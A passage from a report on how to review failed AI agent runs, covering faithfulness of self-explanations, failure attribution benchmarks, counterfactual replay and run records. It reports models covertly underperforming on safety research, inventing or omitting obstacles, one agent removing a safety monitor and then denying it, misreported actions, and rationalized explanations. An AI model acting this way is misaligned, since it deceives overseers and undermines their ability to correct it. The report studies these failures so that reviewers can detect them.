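The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. Because the predictors were often right without help, Mayne and colleagues divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

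If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 30 percent, because their error rate fell by 9 points out of 30. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

So the explanations carry information about how a model decides, but much of that information may not come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the substitutes. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

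Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which counts against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that they have no access at all. In the same figures, an outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's students predicted almost exactly how other readers would say the messy crib had affected them.

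Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. The rate was about 15 percent for the smallest model and about 7 percent for the leading ones.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose what a self-driving car should do. The car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle cannot explain the second choice, but a preference for sparing the women can explain both. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

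Explanations were least useful on such dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for questions about diabetes. An agent's decisions are also harder to explain, because the models answered single questions that each involved a short list of features and explained themselves at the time, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone asks about one of them. Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the models had a clear incentive to misreport its reasons. A reviewer can't tell from an average gain, even a large one, whether to believe a particular explanation of a bad decision.

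### A tool that did nothing

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether agents' reports about themselves change when the task stays the same. He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task. The agent had to submit data that would pass a check, but the software rejected every submission and gave a new requirement each time. With every action, the agent also had to describe its state in a few words and rate its distress from 1 to 7.

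Some agents had a second tool, described as a way to return the system to a neutral state and recommended for moments of "elevated processing strain." It only sent back a message that the reset was complete. The other agents had a tool that reported, in neutral language, that the system was running normally.

None of the 200 runs succeeded, but after an agent used the "reset" tool, its distress rating fell by an average of 1.17 points by the next action. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated", with a rating of 5, to "cautiously optimistic", with a rating of 3. The neutral tool had smaller effects, with no change for Claude Opus 4.5.

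Szeider then kept the soothing description but had the tool return a neutral message. The ratings fell by about as much as before, so most of the effect came from the description rather than the reply. In another version, he told the agents that the soothing language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. The effect persisted in two of the four models.

Szeider allows that the ratings may have been accurate, since the wording may have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly. Similarly, a patient can accurately report less pain after taking a sugar pill, although the pill has treated nothing. In either case, the rating is a bad guide to the task, and a reviewer who reads "I'm now confident this will work" in a run record should not assume that anything has improved.

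Szeider's test is only indirect evidence about reasons, because the agents reported states during the run instead of explaining decisions. But a later explanation also depends on the words in front of the model, including the reviewer's. If the reviewer's question suggests a reason, the model may repeat it in its answer.

### Explanations in a poker game

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly studied reasons for decisions. They had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against one another and against simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each move, a model wrote a short rationale and filled in a structured record of its claims about the situation. The researchers could compare these claims with the move and with facts such as the cost of staying in the hand relative to the size of the pot.

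A rule-based program and a language model checked each explanation. An explanation counted as faithful if it agreed with the move and the facts of the game. It counted as rationalized if it contradicted them, gave an implausible justification or left out a belief that mattered to the decision.

Most explanations were faithful before the dealer turned over any shared cards, when players know little and have few options. Once shared cards appeared, the proportion of rationalized explanations rose sharply, then stayed about the same for the rest of the hand. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex. This is a problem for after-action reviews, which people seem to need most after complicated events.

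Part of the rise could come from worse play or worse judging. A player who overestimates a hand, bets because of it and says so has reported the reason faithfully, but a check against the real odds could mark the player as rationalizing. More complex hands offer more chances for such mistakes. The judges were also less reliable in the later stages, and even overall, their scores correlated only weakly with the rule-based scores (0.29 to 0.39).

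Another part of the experiment tested more directly what caused the players' decisions. Each player kept written profiles of its opponents, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. Wang and colleagues changed one score, left everything else alone and asked for the decision again. The move changed about a quarter of the time, and nearly nine in ten of the changes were in the expected direction. They also reran the decisions with the scores unchanged, to make sure that ordinary variation between runs did not explain the difference. If a player says it folded because an opponent rarely bluffs, a test like this can show whether that belief affects its decision.

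### What tests of faithfulness can miss

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that most current tests can establish whether an explanation is faithful. A common test is to delete the words that the explanation mentions and see whether the model changes its answer. But a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also keep its answer for the wrong reason. Models sometimes still label a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion. Text with words missing may also look so odd that a model refuses to answer.

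Mayne and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using real cases instead of edited ones. They also estimated how much randomness in the model's answers limited their results. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the measured gain was 36 percent. Someone who always knew the model's most likely answer could have achieved 78 percent, so randomness explained less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

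But a test of prediction can't fully settle what caused a decision. The explanations from unrelated models improved predictions, although those models had no part in the original decisions. A plausible guess about why someone acted often helps predict what they will do next, but it can still be wrong about that occasion.

### How training changes what a model reports

Developers train models partly by scoring their output and making high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score depends on what a model writes about its own behavior, training may change what it writes without changing how it behaves.

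Suppose developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and someone who reads only the reasoning could not tell which happened.

Google avoids training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, in order to keep that reasoning informative, according to a passage from its safety report in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. A model's answers to later questions may be even more exposed to pressure from training, since developers routinely train models on the replies that users see.

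A model may also be able to alter its written reasoning when told to. In one set of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. This shows that a model can control the text more than a reviewer might assume, though not that it would hide something unprompted.

OpenAI found that two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out "known obstacles" when they reported on their work, according to the system card (a report on safety tests) that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The word "known" suggests that the models had noticed the obstacles. The finding does not show whether training caused the change.

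GPT-6 Astra also reported obstacles that did not exist. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed this when they used the model for safety research. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. It met about 10 percent of the hidden scoring criteria on the safety tasks and 16 percent on the others.

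That comparison showed that the description of the task mattered, but not why it did. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggests that the model may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly, and says there is no evidence of a deliberate strategy. A reviewer who read only one session would have seen an agent that had run into trouble and explained the delay.

### How agents differ from human participants

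People and language models can both give a sensible reason that does not explain the decision. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did this with the stockings, and GPT-5.2 did it in the driving dilemma. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

The causes are different, though. A pilot may have forgotten what he was thinking, be misled by hindsight or want to protect his reputation. A model produces an explanation from the text it has and from tendencies it acquired in training, which can include agreeing with the user. A person can also report a thought that no one recorded, as the nurse in the late-injection case did when she remembered thinking that the order was on its way. If an agent wrote nothing before it acted, a later session that has only the log has no such memory.

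A reviewer can question an agent in ways that are impossible with a person. The reviewer can cut the record off just before the outcome, so that hindsight cannot affect the answer. The reviewer can also ask the same question in twenty fresh sessions, none of which contains the earlier answers. If the answers vary widely, the reviewer has little reason to believe any one of them.

Agreement among copies of a model is less informative than agreement among members of a team. The nurse, the resident and the lead physician each knew something the others did not, so their accounts could correct one another. Twenty copies of a model have the same record and training, so they may all make the same plausible guess.

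### What to ask an agent

An agent's answers are most useful for deciding where to look. Whether the reviewer needs other evidence depends on the question.

| Question to the agent | What the answer is good for | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which information did you rely on? | Finding the relevant part of a long record | What the agent had received before the decision |
| What got in your way, and what did you skip? | Following up any problem it mentions; silence proves nothing | Error messages, missing files and the finished work |
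| Why did you choose this action? | Suggesting a cause to test | Repeated runs with and without the supposed cause |
| What would you do if this detail were different? | Making a prediction | Giving the agent that case |
| Did you do what I asked? | Very little | The log and the finished work |

A reviewer should not rely on the agent's own account of what it did, because the agent may answer a direct question falsely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it when the user asked. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back another model partly because it sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. A reviewer can settle such a question by checking the log or the changed code, without having to explain the agent's motives.

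Determining an agent's motives takes more work. To find out why its agent removed the monitor, OpenAI plans to compare the agent's behavior in paired tests, continue the run repeatedly from the same point, and examine the model's internal activity.

Reviewers can test an agent's stated reason without access to the model's internals. Suppose a hiring agent accepted an application that gave a fictional place name that looks European. The reviewer should first ask an open question, such as "What did you use to decide where this applicant lives?", because "Did the spelling mislead you?" suggests an answer. If the agent cites the spelling, the reviewer can submit the same application several times with the original name and several times with an equally fictional one that doesn't look European. If the agent accepts both versions equally often, the spelling probably wasn't the reason.

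## Can a review find the step that made an AI agent fail, and prevent a repeat?

A reviewer can often find a step where a different action would have made a failed run succeed, and can test this by returning the agent to that step and letting it continue with the correction. In one such test, the highest-scoring model's corrections raised agents' success rate by about 51 percentage points. There is much less evidence that reviews prevent later failures. An agent keeps nothing from a review unless somebody changes its instructions, memory, tools or training.

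### Naming the step that went wrong

Failure attribution means identifying the step that made a run fail and, in a team of agents, the agent responsible. To test whether language models could do this, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 labeled failures from 127 multi-agent systems (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). The agents in each system worked together to answer questions, for example by browsing the web and reading files.

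A run may contain several mistakes, some harmless. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, assuming the earlier steps stay the same and the agents do the later steps properly. If a run has more than one decisive error, they use the earliest.

Three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened, but nobody ran the experiment that this definition describes. The experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of them, depending on the expert. At best, language models that read the same logs named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

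Newer models find the right step more often in these logs but still often miss it in longer ones. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested five existing methods with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the right step in 30 to 36 percent of the Who&When failures, but in only 3 to 13 percent of 1,140 new failures, which averaged 156 steps. A method the researchers designed for long runs found it in 24.1 percent of the new failures. In one of these runs, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as if they covered two nights. Later checks fixed a different mistake in the budget but left the lodging total wrong.

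People also struggle to find the step that made an agent fail. Pairs of annotators who independently labeled the same long run chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 percent of the time. Experts settled these disagreements before the labels became final, but a model that misses the official step may still have picked one that a careful person would choose.

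A failed run may also have more than one step that a reviewer could reasonably blame. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A reviewer could correct the run by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by entering the right amount at step 40, but if the run is labeled with a single step, only one of these answers counts as correct.

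A high score for finding the failed step can also be meaningless. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. In three groups of failed runs, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of these agents had failed by giving up and handing the customer to a human. No single action had made the goal unreachable, so the labeling convention placed the failure where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run.

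Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to look for an action that had made success impossible. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11 percent). On these failures, the last-step rule does little better than chance. The language model GPT-4o tended to name an earlier cause and scored worse than the rule, though an earlier cause may be more useful to someone trying to fix the agent.

The rule does much worse on other tests. It correctly identifies about 12 percent of the failures in the harder part of Who&When, though this still beats the original study's best result on that part, 8.8 percent. A failure attribution score therefore means little without the score of a fixed guess for comparison.

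Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs with known causes. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. But the runs average only 7.5 steps, and an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

### Replaying the decision

In counterfactual replay, the reviewer restores the run to the moment before a chosen step, changes one action and lets the agent continue. The Who&When experts had to imagine this experiment. The 1994 program Debrief similarly reran a simulated pilot's decisions with one piece of information missing.

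Canale and Soulis use replay to score the models that diagnose failures. Their agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online retailer. The same actions always have the same results in the simulation, so the researchers can restore any moment by repeating the recorded actions and confirming that every response matches the record.

The diagnosing model is given the whole record and told that the run failed, but not why. It picks one step and one replacement action. It can't pass advice to the agent, because the software discards any free-text reasons. The same agent then continues from the replacement action without further help, five times. The researchers also replay the agent's original action five times from the same point to check whether the agent would have recovered anyway.

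score = success rate after the changed action − success rate after the original action

Suppose a hiring agent should shortlist only people who live in Europe, but at step 12 it accepts an applicant from a fictional town. A reviewer replaces the acceptance with a map search for the town, and the agent then finishes the task correctly in four of five runs (80%). When the reviewer replays the original acceptance, the agent later removes the applicant in one of five runs (20%). The score for the map search is the difference, 60 points. Without the second set of runs, the reviewer would have credited the map search with all 80 points.

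Ten continuations are too few to settle a single case. If the map search made no difference and five of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, at least four of those five successes would fall in the map-search runs by chance about one time in ten. Five of each was enough for Canale and Soulis because they averaged over many failures.

The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results do not reliably rank the models. Some models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15 points when retested with more reasoning. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because those runs contained several separate mistakes.

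The comparison with the original action matters because the agent went on to succeed 28 percent of the time when the researchers picked a step at random and changed nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step to change and 28.1 when it had to change the last one.

One of the failures shows how much the choice of action matters. An agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries, but its email about the payment was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Two other models went back nine steps and made the agent look up an order. It then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none without the lookup. GPT-6 Luna's new email and Claude Fable 5.1's order check both scored 60 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the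 amount of a refund just before the email, and the success rate fell from three in five to none.

A repair can therefore work without correcting the original cause. This hardly matters to the customer waiting for an email, but such a repair may not prevent a repeat. An agent that is given the right refund amount at step 40 has still not read the policy, and it may skip it again with the next customer.

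The results also come from a narrow set of failures. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, and 41 of the 62 came from one small model. Replay may be less useful for a failure that happens once in fifty runs, because the original action will usually succeed on replay.

### Explaining a failure and stopping one

The same researchers asked five models to supervise runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could either allow the action or replace it. It could replace only one action per run, and it did not know whether the run would fail. Of the 87 runs, 25 were going to succeed.

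GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosing failures afterward, with 45.2 points, but it was the weakest of the five live supervisors, with 30.6 points on the same 62 failures. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between them.

GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and in 81 percent of the failing runs it made the agent read something instead of correcting the agent's next action. The agent could then make the same mistake later. When the model reviewed a run afterward, it had the outcome and could identify where the run had failed. People in a debrief have the same advantage, so a convincing review is weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught the problem in time.

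### When a replay is not the same run

A replay can mislead if the restored moment differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 moments from a test in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each one five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 percent.

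The saved data omitted the position in the random-number sequence that decided which calls would fail. When the researchers restored that as well, all 24 matched. The final scores had been the same throughout, so comparing only results would have missed the fault. The test shows that a reviewer should first replay the unchanged run and compare it with the record step by step. It used no language model, so it does not show how much such differences would change an agent's decisions.

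Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish between changing what an agent reads and changing the world it acts in. If an agent deletes a customer's file and the reviewer removes only the mention of the deletion from the agent's history, the agent continues with the file missing and no record of the deletion, a combination that could never have occurred. To learn the full effect of the deletion, the reviewer has to go back to before it happened.

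### What a run has to leave behind

Nobody can replay or check a run if the software did not save enough of it. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Vispute and Kadam of Oracle propose a standard record for each run. Together with what replay requires, it suggests saving:

- the request, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the versions of the model and prompt
- the documents the agent actually received, which may be fewer than those it could have searched
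- every tool call, with its exact input and output
- what the agent said at each step about its purpose, what it concluded and how that changed its plan
- each version of the plan, and the step that led to a revision
- the starting state of files and databases, and any random numbers that affected the run

Their example is an agent that investigates failed connections to a database. It plans to check each part of the network in order, but at the second step it finds that one server is refusing connections. It then drops the plan and examines that server, which had run out of memory. To improve the plan, a reviewer needs to know whether the agent was still following it when it checked the servers or had recognized a code in the error message. The reviewer can't tell which from the command alone.

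The stated purposes are still the agent's own account, which may not be faithful. Vispute and Kadam therefore use separate software to record tool calls, commands and file changes where the agent cannot alter them, and later compare that record with the agent's account. They describe an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had gone to Ashburn. The comparison can catch that kind of error without anyone judging the agent's reasoning.

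Reviewers can also use the record to replay an old case with a new model or prompt, using the saved tool results instead of running the tools again. This works only as long as the new run makes the same tool calls, because there is no saved result for a search that the old agent never ran. Vispute and Kadam had tried the record with one agent but had not yet tested it across different kinds of work.

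A complete record can be too long to use. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. They cut each session off before the objection and asked eight models to find a decision the user should check, along with the evidence for it. Given the raw record, the models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. For three of the models, the average fell from 67 percent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 percent in the longest.

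Sun and colleagues got somewhat better results by grouping the record's entries by task, with each request next to the actions and responses that followed. All eight models then found evidence more often, in 37 to 61 percent of sessions. The researchers also built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a check of an outside service had passed only because the software reused an old response. In another, test data had leaked into training and made the results look better. Codex reported all five problems with the added reviews and none without them, but five chosen cases can't show how often the reviews would help or raise false alarms.

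### Do lessons carry over to the next run?

A language model's parameters do not change while it works, so an agent starts a new session unchanged unless someone has put the lesson where it will affect the agent, such as in a memory it reads.

Reflexion (2023), by Noah Shinn and colleagues, was an early attempt to automate such reviews. After failing a task, the agent wrote a short account of what had gone wrong, stored it and read it before trying again. The models of that time are long out of date, but developers still use the idea.

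A more recent paper, *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found that neither similar self-reflection nor advice from a separate critic repaired more failures than restarting the task with no guidance. It compared the three methods on 536 failures by three systems of cooperating agents on web tasks, giving each method up to three attempts. For self-reflection, the agents were shown their failed answer and asked what might be wrong with it. Restarting repaired 37 of the failures (6.9 percent).

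Luan and colleagues then replayed each run up to a suspicious step and gave the agent specific evidence of the problem. This repaired 20.2 percent of the failures (108) in a single attempt. Specific guidance at the right moment seems to work better than a general prompt to reflect, which fits the rule that a debrief should concern a particular event. But the agents were redoing the task they had just failed, so the result doesn't show how they would handle the next one.

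Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, came closer to testing whether lessons carry over, because they gave an agent the records of other agents' failures. On each of five open-ended programming and machine learning tasks, two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had up to eight hours to improve on a known solution. Both could read the solution and an explanation of it. One could also read a record of what earlier agents had tried and why it had failed. The researchers had removed from this record any attempt that beat the known solution.

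The agent with the failure records made a useful start sooner than the agent without them on all five tasks. On one task, it decided to write a library of code by hand after 9 minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours to reach the same idea. On another task, the records marked one approach as unworkable. The agent without them tried that approach after 19 minutes, gave up, and tried it again more than five hours later because it had lost track of the first failure.

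The final results were mixed.

| | Agent with failure records | Agent without them |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier useful start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 tasks | 0 tasks |
| Better final score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 tasks | 2 tasks |
| Better final score, older Claude Sonnet 4.5 (only the 2 tasks above) | 2 tasks | 0 tasks |

On one of the two tasks where the agent with the records did worse, it kept to a design recommended in the records, while the agent without them found a way to compress the input that was not in the records. The older model did better with the records on both tasks, perhaps because it was less able to think of such ideas itself. Liu and colleagues suggest labeling each lesson with the model it came from, so that a stronger model can give it less weight.

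Each task pitted one agent against another, so some of these results could be due to luck. The records also came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the benefit may not carry over to new ones. A company's hiring agent, for example, would need to apply the lesson from a mistake to applicants it has never seen.

A badly written lesson can also do harm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. The apparent source of a claim may matter too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory than when it seemed to come from their own reasoning. This is a reason to have a fresh session look for the mistake instead of asking the agent to check its own work.

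### A proposed review of one failed run

The procedure proposed below combines the steps of an Army after-action review with the methods above, and nobody has tested the combination.

Somebody first has to notice that the run failed, which can be hard because an agent can stop early and still give a fluent answer. Naagarajan and Streif found that one language model judged 99 percent of customer service runs to be failures. A monitor that compared the agent's internal activity with that of successful runs did better. But if 5 percent of runs fail and the monitor wrongly flags 10 percent of the successful ones, three-quarters of the runs it flags will have succeeded. Such a monitor can help people choose which runs to look at first, but a person still has to confirm the failure.

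| Step of the review | Evidence | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was supposed to happen? | The request, the agent's instructions and the test for success, as they stood before the run | Someone who doesn't know the outcome can tell from these what would count as success | The person who requested the work |
| What happened? | Tool calls, files and results recorded by separate software | Compare them with the agent's own report | The engineer who runs the agent |
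| Why did it happen? | Two or three suspect steps, the reasoning written at the time and the agent's later answers | Replay the changed action and the original action about 20 times each | The engineer who runs the agent |
| What should change? | The cause that the replays support, and other runs with the same problem | Try the changed agent on the failed case, on new cases and on cases it used to get right | A named person who controls the instruction, memory, tool or training data |
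| Did the change work? | Records of later runs | Look for the same failure after a month, and again whenever the model changes | The same named person |

In the invented hiring case, the recruiting manager starts with the request, which was for applicants "based in Europe" and included no instruction to verify addresses. The engineer checks the log and finds that the agent never looked up the town. When she asks the agent how it decided, it cites the spelling of the name. She can test that explanation, but the agent's answer alone doesn't prove it.

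She picks two suspect steps, the acceptance at step 12 and the plan the agent wrote at step 3, which had no address check. Replacing the acceptance with a map search leads to success in 16 of 20 continuations, compared with 4 of 20 for the original action. The difference is again 60 points, but with this many runs, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand. Adding an address check to the plan at step 3 works about as well.

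Either change would have made the run succeed. The change at step 3 is the better basis for a lasting fix because it applies to every applicant. So the manager adds a sentence to the standing instructions telling the agent to look up each town, and the engineer gives the agent a map tool. If they had only told the agent about its mistake in the old session, it would not have remembered the correction in the next one.

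They then test the new instructions on applications the agent has not seen. Some list other fictional towns with European-sounding names, and others list real villages so small that an overcautious agent might reject them. If the agent now rejects applicants from real villages, the fix has replaced one error with another, and the manager has to rewrite the sentence.

The full procedure is far too much work for every failure, but it makes sense for failures that are damaging or keep coming back. For a harmless failure, comparing the log with the request may be enough. When an action has effects outside the computer, such as a payment, the engineer also needs a safe copy of the system before replaying anything.

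### Why the human results do not transfer

Debriefs improve people's performance by roughly half a standard deviation, but there is no basis for expecting the same from reviews of agents. People take part in the discussion and remember its lessons. Some may also prepare better because colleagues will review their work, or speak up more because they trust the team. A review changes an agent only through whatever someone edits afterward, so even a very good discussion may achieve nothing if it leads to a vague instruction. A single precise sentence might remove an error completely.

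Gains measured in standard deviations also can't be compared directly between people and agents. Repeated runs of one agent may vary much less than people do, and a small standard deviation can make a modest gain look very large, as may have happened with the Navy teams. Success rates on new tasks would be easier to interpret.

Researchers could measure the benefit of reviews by randomly choosing which failures in a large set get a full review. For the rest, they could spend the same time and computing power on general improvements to the instructions, such as telling the agent to check its work. They would then compare how often each version of the agent failed on similar tasks not used in the reviews, and how often it failed on tasks that the original agent got right.
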